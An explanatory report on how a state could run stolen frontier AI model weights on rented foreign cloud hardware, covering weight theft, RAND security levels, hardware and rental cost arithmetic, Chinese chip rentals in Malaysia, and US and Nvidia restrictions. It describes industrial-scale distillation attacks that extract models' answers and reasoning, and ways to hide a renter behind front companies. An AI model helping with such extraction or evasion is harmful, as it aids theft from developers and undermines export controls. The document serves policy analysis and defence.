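# Running stolen AI models on rented and foreign-hosted computers

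## What is the cloud route for a stolen AI model?

The cloud route means using rented computers, usually in another country, to run an AI model that a state has stolen or copied. A large model is useless without a lot of hardware. Spies can copy the model file, but the chips needed to run it are expensive and scarce, and for several years the United States has restricted their sale to China and some other countries. A data center in Malaysia or Japan can run a program for a customer anywhere in the world, so a state that cannot import the chips may be able to rent them abroad.

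### The file and the hardware

The thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. Training is the expensive part of building a model. In a 2024 report on securing weights, the US research organisation RAND put the computing behind GPT-4 at thousands of GPU-years and cited a reported training cost of $78 million. A large training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

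Inference means running the finished model to produce answers, and each answer costs very little. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $7 per million words. A token is a piece of a word, and three words make about four tokens.

A thief doesn't have to pay to train the model. According to RAND, the thief then needs only two things to use it without restriction: computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how its weights fit together. The architecture is a small amount of information that many employees know, and an expert might work it out from the weights. Of the two, a government can stop only computing power at a border.

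The computing power also has to be the right kind. The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or beats the best of its time) can take up terabytes, and the machine has to read a large share of them for every token it produces. An ordinary server can store the weights but would produce tokens far too slowly to be useful. Operators instead use accelerators, usually called GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200, which combine very fast memory with many arithmetic units. A model of that size does not fit on one accelerator, so operators spread each running copy, or replica, over several. The $7 figure assumes a provider that keeps its replicas busy with many users at once. A ministry with one replica and forty analysts would pay much more per word, because idle chips cost nearly as much as busy ones.

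The number of replicas a thief needs depends on the purpose. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia would make no money selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the GPUs and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. He makes an exception for a very good model that the developer had never released. A state that wants the model for its own intelligence work or hacking doesn't have to compete on price, and can presumably manage with far fewer replicas.

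### Why renting fell outside the chip rules

American chip controls developed around shipments. An exporter needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, before shipping a listed chip to a restricted buyer. A customer who rents computing power instead logs in, sends data and gets data back, while the chips, which may have been supplied lawfully, stay where they are.

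*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes the two gaps that this left as of May 2026. BIS could have attached conditions on remote use when it licensed chip exports to data centers abroad, but historically had not. It had few tools for data centers inside the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even when the company's parent is foreign. Tan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Chinese customers preferred the foreign data centers anyway, since the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. A BIS rule in force since November 19, 2026 has narrowed the gap abroad by requiring licences for chips in data centers that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

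Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still need on-site chips, which rules out a rented connection. A state could do without on-site chips for intelligence analysis and most of what it would want from a stolen language model.

### Stolen, distilled or downloaded

A thief who takes the weights has an exact copy of the model. The developer's account bans, usage limits and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to the stolen copy.

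Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal them. China has embraced these open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). A large open-weight model takes the same sort of hardware to run as a stolen one. The popularity of open-weight models also makes stolen ones harder to detect, because a Chinese customer running a large language model looks ordinary to a cloud provider.

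Distillation is a different method, in which a developer prompts one model and trains another on the responses. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate hearing that developers now commonly use it to make synthetic training data, which differs somewhat from the technique Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Much distillation is routine. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own large models, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it.

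The dispute over distillation concerns companies that collect answers in bulk from a rival's model without permission. CNAS explains that, besides imitating the answers, these companies can have the stronger model write out its reasoning, clean their training data or grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems. The result is a new model with some of the original's skill. Its maker never has access to the original weights, so securing them doesn't prevent distillation. The maker still needs accelerators to train and run the new model, although the American company's hardware generates the answers.

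In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of these companies' model development. Moonshot, for instance, allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of the distilled data.

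They advise American developers to look for abnormal accounts and usage, subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation, and pool information with cloud platforms and the aggregators that route requests to many models.

Anthropic says seven Chinese labs ran distillation attacks on Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). China has dismissed the American claims, judging by the headline of Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

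Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. Perhaps the agencies mean later updates of R1 and V3.

The volumes do look large. CNAS cites Anthropic's figure of more than 16 million exchanges by three of the companies, which the researcher Nathan Lambert converts to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Split evenly, that gives each company 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates for the stage of R1's training in which the model learned to imitate good solutions. CNAS describes the difference as "orders of magnitude", which overstates it. It is also unclear how much the tokens improved the companies' models. CNAS concedes that measuring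 this directly would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data.

### Has a state stolen frontier weights?

As of December 5, 2026, no government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The September advisory concerns models' answers, not their weights. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Neither report concerned a state operation. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor, according to attacksurfaceai's newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*. That access let the group use the model but did not give it a copy.

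The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nothing has happened. RAND found that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of never became public.

RAND's report lists 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, from software flaws to bribery, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 3 should keep out criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. Level 4 should withstand most standard operations by leading state groups, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that level 5 was impossible at the time and that the missing defences might take about five years to build. Its experts disagreed sharply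 about the upper levels, as some thought level 3 would stop everyone and others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top state.

The size of the file offers some protection because terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) concludes that size offers much less protection than defenders had assumed.

The leading companies are far below level 5. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, recounts the report and Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact score, but it does little to change the larger point, because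 Anthropic had already said in its own August risk report that its safeguards do not cover state attackers with chains of previously unknown exploits, and that no frontier developer meets that bar.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of getting developers to improve security. It finds that legally binding standards have the best chance against state attackers but cost industry the most. Weights are easier to guard than research know-how. A developer can keep weights on a few closely watched machines, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). Know-how mostly helps states that can afford to train a model, while stolen weights help those that can only afford to run one, so the supply of rented chips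 matters much more after a theft of weights.

### Who signs the contract

Suppose the theft has succeeded and the state wants foreign chips. It could go about this in four ways.

- Own name: a company from the thief's country rents from an independent foreign provider and does not hide who it is. The provider knows the nationality of its customer, though not necessarily what the customer means to run.
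- Front company: the customer is a firm registered somewhere unremarkable, with the state behind it. Tan notes that anonymous shell companies can obscure who really owns a renter.
- Home provider abroad: a cloud company from the thief's own country runs data centers elsewhere and lets the state, or a firm close to it, use them.
- Friendly host: another government, or a company under its control, runs the model on its own chips and knows what it is doing.

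With an own-name tenant or a front company, the provider is an outside business that might refuse service if it knew enough, so customer screening (checks on who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants) can help. A home provider or a friendly host doesn't want to refuse, so its screening is nearly worthless. The remaining options are controlling which chips reach the data center and whatever diplomatic pressure Washington can apply.

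### What the customer can buy

The products on sale differ in how much of the machine the customer controls, and a stolen model cannot run on all of them.

Most businesses buy finished model access, in which the provider runs a model from its catalogue and the customer sends prompts and gets answers. Amazon Web Services offers Claude this way, and CNAS notes that the requests go to Amazon rather than to Anthropic. A customer can't run stolen weights on such a service because it runs only the models in the catalogue. But the service is one of the channels for distillation, so the prompt monitoring that the three agencies recommend is relevant here. That monitoring would not catch someone who holds the weights, because that person has no reason to send the developer a prompt.

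The simplest form of the cloud route is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent raw computing power and install their own software and models. The provider owns and maintains the accelerators, and the customer decides what to run on them. According to Tan, cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, although they have the technical means to do so.

In a whole-cluster lease, one tenant takes a large block of linked accelerators, sometimes an entire data center, for years. Tan describes Chinese customers reserving capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years. A deal that size involves lawyers and lenders, which makes it harder to pass off a fake customer as real. But it may also leave the provider dependent on a single tenant, with little reason to ask awkward questions.

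Colocation is the rental of space, power and cooling for servers that the tenant owns or controls. The landlord may know almost nothing about what the servers are running. But the tenant must first obtain the accelerators and bring them into the country, and the older controls on shipments apply in full. Colocation is therefore a poor fit for a state that turned to renting because it could not buy chips, unless a domestic provider or a friendly government already has them.

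## How much hardware must a state rent?

One running copy of a frontier-sized model needs 8 to 32 accelerators, depending on the chip, and costs roughly $1 million a year at November 2026 rents. A small intelligence unit could manage with one or two copies. A service for a whole country would need well over a thousand accelerators and cost more than $100 million a year in rent.

### Fitting the model into memory

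While a model is running, all of its weights have to sit in the accelerators' fast memory. The sum is simple:

*memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter*

A model's parameters, or weights, take up one byte each when stored at 8 bits, so a model with 2 trillion parameters needs 2 terabytes (TB). American developers don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so 2 trillion is a guess, though a reasonable one. Two of the largest Chinese models had 1.6 trillion parameters in mid-2026, and MiniMax was working on one with 2.7 trillion, according to Reuters reporting in Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

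An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 25 of them could hold the 2 TB of weights with no memory to spare. The practical number is 32, because H100s usually come in servers of eight and a running model needs spare memory. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) gives a total for the newer B200 that works out to 192 GB per chip, so 11 could hold the weights and the practical number is 16.

The table below extends the calculation to two other Nvidia chips. The hourly rents come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and the last column is based on the state renting the chips all year.

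| Accelerator | Memory each | Fewest that hold 2 TB | In whole servers of eight | Hourly rent each, 28 November 2026 | Rent per replica per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 25 | 32 | $2.95 | $0.83 million |
| H200 | 141 GB | 15 | 16 | $6.88 | $0.96 million |
| B200 | 192 GB | 11 | 16 | $9.52 | $1.33 million |
| B300 | 288 GB | 7 | 8 | $10.85 | $0.76 million |

The B300 row is tight, since eight of them have 2.3 TB between them and the weights take 2.

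Storing the same model at 4 bits per parameter would halve the memory it needs. Moonshot AI did this with most of Kimi K3, the open-weight model it released in July 2026. Kimi K3 is probably the best public stand-in for a stolen frontier model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that independent measures place it within one generation of the American frontier. Moonshot reports on the model card (*Kimi K3*, Hugging Face) that it scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored ten points below Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

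K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which should take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits each. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the file and measured 1.56 TB (*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference*, 2026). The file is larger because Moonshot kept some parts at higher precision and each block of 4-bit numbers needs a scaling factor.

K3 barely fits on one server of eight B300s, or needs at least 16 GPUs if they are B200s, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) from vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models. Eight B200s have 1,536 GB, about 25 GB too little for the weights alone. The accompanying recipe, *Kimi K3*, uses two servers of H200s, and Hyperstack got the model running on 32 H100s. The smallest replicas of K3 are thus the same size as those in the table.

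K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights belong to 896 blocks called experts, and it uses only 16 of them for each token, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. But different requests use different experts, so a busy server reads nearly the whole model, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains for an earlier model of this type. The state must therefore rent enough memory for the total number of parameters, even though the amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active number.

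### Memory for each conversation

A model also needs working memory for every conversation in progress. For each token it has read or written, it stores a set of numbers called keys and values, which later tokens refer back to. Without this store, the KV cache, it would have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. In a conventional design the size is

*cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number*

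The factor of 2 counts one key and one value, and the heads are parallel parts of the mechanism that looks back at earlier tokens. A model with 93 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number stores about 0.38 MB per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, which is normal for an agent working through a large codebase, takes 38 GB. Eight such conversations would fill the memory left over on the eight B300s in the example.

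K3's design uses much less memory. Only 24 of its 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the conversation, and each stores 576 compressed numbers per token, according to the architecture figures in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. At 2 bytes per number, that is about 28 KB per token, or 2.8 GB for the same conversation. The other layers keep a fixed-size store.

Hyperstack's server log matches this figure. The company advertises K3's full million-token window on its 32 H100s, but the log records a cache with room for only 140,352 tokens across all users.

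A state that steals a model has to use the design that comes with the weights. If the model has a conventional cache, the state may need several times as many chips as it would to run the same number of long conversations on K3.

### From replicas to output

Once the model fits, the amount of hardware depends on how much text the state wants:

*accelerators = tokens needed per second ÷ tokens per second per accelerator*

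The second number varies enormously. A server that handles many requests together reads the weights once for the whole batch, so its total output rises, though each user waits longer.

In early 2025, DeepSeek published rare figures from a real service, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. Over 24 hours, its V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek used 278 servers at the peak and 227 on average, each with eight H800s (a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China). The average works out to about 1,814 chips, each generating about 1,070 tokens per second. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so the service must have been generating around 90,000 answers at any moment. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the chips would have cost $87,072 for the day.

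About two months later, outsiders reported matching DeepSeek's performance with open-source software on 96 rented H100s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that each server read 52,300 tokens and wrote 22,300 per second.

For a 2026 model on 2026 chips, SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives 6,083 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* gives 3,976. Both count tokens read as well as written, and the test simulates coding agents, which reread a long history at every step, so the figures are not directly comparable with DeepSeek's 1,070.

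SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* reports that B300s can run about seven agent sessions at once at roughly 75 tokens per second each. If that refers to one server of eight B300s, the server processes 37,200 tokens per second but writes only about 525 of them, or 1.4%. In DeepSeek's service, more than a fifth of the tokens were written. Dividing a country's expected output by 6,083 would therefore greatly underestimate the number of chips it must rent.

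SemiAnalysis prices the B300 at $2.26 to $3.00 an hour, based on its own cost model and a July survey, which works out to $0.10 to $0.14 per million tokens. At EconoTimes' price of $10.85 an hour, a million tokens cost about $0.50, but EconoTimes doesn't name the index behind its figures. A tenant with a long lease would probably pay an hourly rate between the two. The H100 price is more certain. In October, completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

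Older chips can hold K3 but run it slowly and expensively. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* puts the H200's cost at $4.85 per million tokens, 16 to 46 times the B300's. Hyperstack's 32 H100s generated a total of 14 tokens per second for four simultaneous users. At $64 an hour for the cluster, that is about $1,270 per million output tokens, compared with the $15 Moonshot charges on its own service.

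Some of this gap is specific to K3. The H100 and H200 have no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, so a stolen 8-bit model might do better on them, as DeepSeek's model did. Hyperstack also linked its servers with ordinary Ethernet and didn't use a standard technique for speeding up output.

The rest is engineering, where a thief is at a disadvantage. The vLLM team had K3 working well on the day of its release because it had prepared for the model's unusual design and written special code for it. No outside team will do that for a stolen model, so the state's own engineers would have to adapt the software to an unpublished architecture. In the first months, the output they get might well be closer to Hyperstack's than to SemiAnalysis's.

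### What three kinds of user would pay

Suppose a small unit of forty analysts each get 50,000 tokens of answers per working day, or roughly 37,000 words. That averages about 70 tokens per second over an eight-hour day, which one server of eight B300s can easily supply. Runpod, a company that rents such servers, recommends a single one for internal use with few simultaneous users. Renting it for a year costs $760,000, or $19,000 per analyst. That works out to about $1,500 per million tokens, a hundred times Moonshot's price, because the chips are idle most of the time.

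Hackers would need more hardware than analysts would, because their agents run around the clock. At seven sessions per server, thirty agents need five servers, which together cost $3.8 million a year.

A fleet of a thousand agents working at once would take about 143 of these servers, or 1,144 chips, and cost $109 million a year. The state could spend much less by renting Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a cabinet that links 72 chips closely enough to work as one machine. SemiAnalysis puts its cost per token at about a quarter of the B300's at that speed. If market rents follow the same proportion, the fleet would cost about $28 million a year. The state could also cut costs by running the agents more slowly, which would be fine for many tasks.

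DeepSeek's traffic in February 2025 is a fair model for a national service. K3 has 2.8 times as many active parameters as DeepSeek's V3, so the same traffic might take 2.8 times as many chips, or about 5,100 of the H100 class. They would cost $132 million a year at November's rent. Dividing the traffic by SemiAnalysis' figure for throughput per B300 gives 1,477 chips, which would cost $140 million a year. This is a lower bound because written tokens made up a much larger share of DeepSeek's traffic than of the workload behind that figure. Both estimates are crude, and neither includes spare chips for the busiest hours.

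A company doesn't have to be very large to run a service on this scale. Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes a self-funded provider that handles a trillion tokens a week across its models, a little under a fifth of DeepSeek's 2025 traffic. The provider first served K3 on 16 B200 GPUs.

A year of running a stolen model for a small unit would cost a state less than 1% as much as a large training run.

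### Why inference divides among sites

Each replica holds the whole model and can answer a request alone. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) shows load balancers in DeepSeek's system distributing incoming requests among servers that work in parallel. The replicas don't need to exchange data, so a state could keep ten of them in ten data centers in different countries. The only traffic to and from each would be prompts and answers, usually a few kilobytes or megabytes at a time.

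Training a model is harder to spread across sites than running one, because the accelerators work on separate pieces of data and must combine their corrections to the model at every step before any can continue. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, one set of corrections at 16 bits is 4 TB. Sending it between two sites at 10 gigabits per second would take 53 minutes, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Researchers have trained much smaller models across distant sites by combining the corrections less often, but the standard method still uses one tightly connected cluster. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and lists the bandwidth between chips among the main limits of current hardware. DeepSeek later served its users with a fleet of about the same size, but it could have spread that fleet over roughly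 a hundred sites, because two of its servers are enough to hold V3.

Spreading agents over many single servers would cost a state more, because the chips within a replica need fast links and larger groups of linked chips are more efficient. According to vLLM, a small group has little memory left for the cache, which limits how many users it can serve. NVIDIA's recipes for K3 use 16 to 32 chips per deployment, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more. Because the GB300 cabinet costs a quarter as much per token, a state using single servers might pay four times as much as one renting whole cabinets. That is a deterrent for a national service, but a small unit that needs only one server can hide it anywhere at no extra cost. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing could therefore catch large users and miss small ones.

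Moving the model to a new site is quick. A 2 TB file takes about 27 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second and about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second. Hyperstack's servers each downloaded K3 in about 32 minutes, at an average of 0.8 GB per second, then took another 11 minutes to load the model and start the service. At that download speed, 2 TB would take about 42 minutes.

Data centers now routinely receive terabytes of data because customers download models like K3. If a provider closes the state's account, the state can run the model elsewhere within hours, provided someone else has a free server and is willing to rent it.

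## Who already rents AI chips abroad, and where?

Chinese technology companies rent Nvidia chips abroad by the tens of thousands, mainly in Southeast Asia and Japan. In most documented cases they wanted the chips to train their own models, and US law allowed the rentals when the companies signed the contracts. None of these cases is evidence that anyone has run a stolen model. But a state that wanted to run one would be a small customer in the same market, hidden among the lawful renters.

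### Five documented cases

Almost all public information about these rentals began as newspaper reporting. In the table, the INF Tech and Tencent cases come from Tan, and the ByteDance figures come from a 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Tan and the committee both describe Alibaba's rentals. The unnamed company appears in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation. A dash means these sources give no figure. The last column shows how many copies of a 2 TB model the chips could hold, calculated at 16 B200s or 32 H100s per copy.

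| Renter | Host | Chips | Contract | Purpose | Copies of a 2 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Data center in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells (the B200's generation) | – | Training AI for finance and science | About 143 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | $1.2 billion | – | About 937 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, in Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | Build-out worth over $2.5 billion | Training language models | About 2,250 |
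| Alibaba | Data centers in Southeast Asia | – | – | Training its Qwen models | – |
| Unnamed Chinese company | Data center in Malaysia | 300 Nvidia servers | Signed through a subsidiary | Training a model | 75 to 150 |

INF Tech's rental, which the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025, is one of the smaller ones. Tan says its 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model (train an existing one further) but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. The claim about training a new model seems too dismissive, because DeepSeek trained V3 on slightly fewer chips that were also older and weaker. For inference, 2,300 Blackwells is about twice as many chips as a fleet of a thousand busy agents would need.

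Tencent's deal, struck in December 2025, works out to $80,000 per chip. If the contract runs for five years, the short end of the range Tan describes as usual in Southeast Asia, Tencent pays about $1.83 an hour for a chip that rented for $9.52 in late November 2026. Rising market prices since the deal may explain some of that gap, but a long commitment probably also brings a large discount. A customer who wants one server for a few months can't expect Tencent's price.

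ByteDance's arrangement is the largest of the five, both in absolute terms and relative to the provider's size. According to the committee, Aolani owned about $100 million of hardware before the deal, so the build-out was worth roughly 25 times the hardware it already had and left it unusually dependent on a single tenant.

Alibaba's case shows that several companies can stand between AI chips and the people using them. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The Malaysian conglomerate YTL owned the building. YTL's staff could have known their tenant without knowing who was using the chips.

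### The suitcases of hard drives

In 2025, four engineers from the unnamed company flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with 15 hard drives full of training data, and took them to a data center where the company had rented 300 servers. They had spent several months preparing. They carried the data because sending it over the internet without attracting attention would have taken too long, and they split the drives among four people to avoid making customs officers suspicious.

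Tom's Hardware reports that each drive held 80 TB, for a total of 4.8 petabytes (4,800 TB). That can't be right, because the largest hard drives on sale in 2025 held less than half as much. The 80 TB is more likely the total for a suitcase or for the whole trip. The difference matters for the engineers' reasoning, because a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take 44 days to transfer 4.8 petabytes but only about 18 hours to transfer 80 TB. Either way, most of the data was for training, and someone who only runs a finished model doesn't have to move it.

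The rental paperwork is more worrying than the luggage. The company had used the same data center before, through a Singapore-registered subsidiary that signed the rental agreement. When Singapore began to tighten controls on AI technology exports, the Malaysian provider asked its Chinese client to register a company in Malaysia instead, to avoid scrutiny. The provider therefore knew who its customer was and suggested the less conspicuous name itself. The case also means that newly registered local companies with foreign parents are common in this market, so that kind of registration is a poor warning sign on its own.

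The headline calls the arrangement "smuggling", but Tom's Hardware describes it as a way to train models without technically breaking the export controls, because the chips stayed in Malaysia and only the data travelled.

### Lawful renters and state-linked ones

Tan wrote in May 2026 that such rentals were "perfectly legal" under US law. The House committee also considers them legal, though it wants Congress to ban them. Its report lists rentals under what China can buy rather than what it must steal. The exceptions would be cases in which the chips had reached the data center unlawfully or were later moved to China. US and Singapore authorities are investigating whether this happened at Megaspeed.

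The committee also says that Chinese companies train their most advanced models on American chips abroad and leave much of their lower-end inference to domestic chips. A foreign cluster that did nothing but inference for users in China would therefore be a little unusual, at least among the big renters. It is hard to say how unusual, since these companies also have customers outside China and might sensibly serve them from Malaysia.

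There is some evidence that the Chinese state is itself interested in using foreign cloud services. Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought access to restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. He doesn't name them or say how many succeeded, and "state-linked" is a broad category in a country where most universities and research institutes are public. His finding doesn't show that an intelligence agency has used such services, and it has no connection to stolen weights.

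We can infer little from the lack of any such case in the public record. Journalists found these rentals because they were big and involved well-known companies, bankers, landlords and suppliers who could talk. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. The US government is therefore unlikely to have known much about rentals of single servers.

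### How big the market is

Malaysia is the center of AI chip rental abroad. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to Teoh (2026), *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. The estimate is uncertain because Malaysian regulations don't require data centers to disclose their end users.

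A B200 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 0.7 gigawatts could power roughly 350,000 of them. The true number must be lower, perhaps much lower, because the capacity also includes ordinary computing such as social media and e-commerce. ByteDance's 36,000 chips would draw about 72 megawatts, or a twentieth of Malaysia's total. A single server of eight B300s, enough for the small intelligence unit in the earlier example, would draw perhaps 20 kilowatts, or 1/70,000 of the total. A fleet for a thousand agents would take only 0.2%.

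By Teoh's figures, Malaysia approved 1.25 billion ringgit of data center investment in 2021 and 95.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Approvals since 2021 total 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion), according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026).

Approved projects are a poor guide to what exists, though. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister counts 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 GW. That is about 17 times the capacity in Teoh's article. Only 55 of the 117 were operating in November, according to Tan Ai Leng. One of Mustaffa's sources, a former manager of a Malaysian data center project, explains part of the gap by saying that operators may reserve far more electricity than they need in order to lock in the price, and accept a penalty if the demand never comes.

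Forecasts for the whole region are even rougher. The research firm Arizton predicts that investment in Southeast Asian data centers will more than double to $35.08 billion by 2031, with Malaysia leading 6 GW of planned capacity, according to Stan (2026), *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031*. Tan cites a projection of more than $30 billion by 2030 and adds that large American cloud companies are putting more than $21 billion into Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. These totals are hard to reconcile with Malaysia's approvals, which are already several times larger. Presumably the forecasts cover annual spending, while the approvals cover everything a developer hopes to build over many years.

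### Nvidia's 49% limit

On November 3, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia, the main supplier to this market, had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The newspaper had five sources, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The limit applies only to new contracts. Nvidia had never set such a limit before, and it told the companies verbally through its sales staff and regional teams. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when the news agency AFP asked about it.

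Nvidia's limit on business from Chinese customers is unwritten, and reports differ on how it is measured. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* points out that operators must now track what share of their business is Chinese. Stan refers to a share of services sold, while Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes a revenue threshold. A provider with a few Chinese tenants on cheap long leases could pass a test based on revenue and fail one based on chips.

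If half of Malaysia's capacity really serves Chinese customers, the average operator was already close to the limit. Companies built around one large Chinese tenant have the most to lose, but their existing contracts are exempt. Udinmwen quotes an industry reaction that the rule "will definitely hurt business", which is probably true for anyone planning another deal like Aolani's.

The limit does almost nothing to stop a state from running a stolen model, because a state that needs one server, or even a hundred, can stay under 49% at nearly any provider. A front company registered in a third country wouldn't count toward the Chinese share unless the provider looked into who owned it. Teoh reports that Nvidia also requires its cloud partners to hand over some information about their customers. That requirement is more relevant to a hidden user than the 49% limit is.

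### Reactions since November 2026

The new BIS rule on chips in foreign data centers came about two weeks after the news of Nvidia's limit. On the day the rule took effect, Alibaba warned that it could affect some of the company's data center expansion abroad and said it was still assessing the consequences, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

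By early December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, according to four people familiar with the plans cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026) reports that Tencent was considering moving as much as half of what it spends on renting and buying Nvidia hardware.

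They may struggle to spend the money. The House committee rates Huawei's leading chip, the Ascend 910C, as comparable to the H100. It also cites an estimate by US officials that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Output has presumably grown since, but three of China's largest buyers are now competing for it.

They also have another lawful source of chips. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications for H200 exports to China case by case, and Beijing then approved purchases by the same three companies. The committee cites reports that more than 400,000 of these chips could reach China's leading AI firms, enough to run 25,000 copies of a 2 TB model at 16 chips per copy. A Chinese agency that wanted only a handful of copies could probably find the hardware at home, so China would rent abroad mainly to get newer chips or to run a large service. A state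 with few advanced chips of its own would have more reason to rent even a single server.

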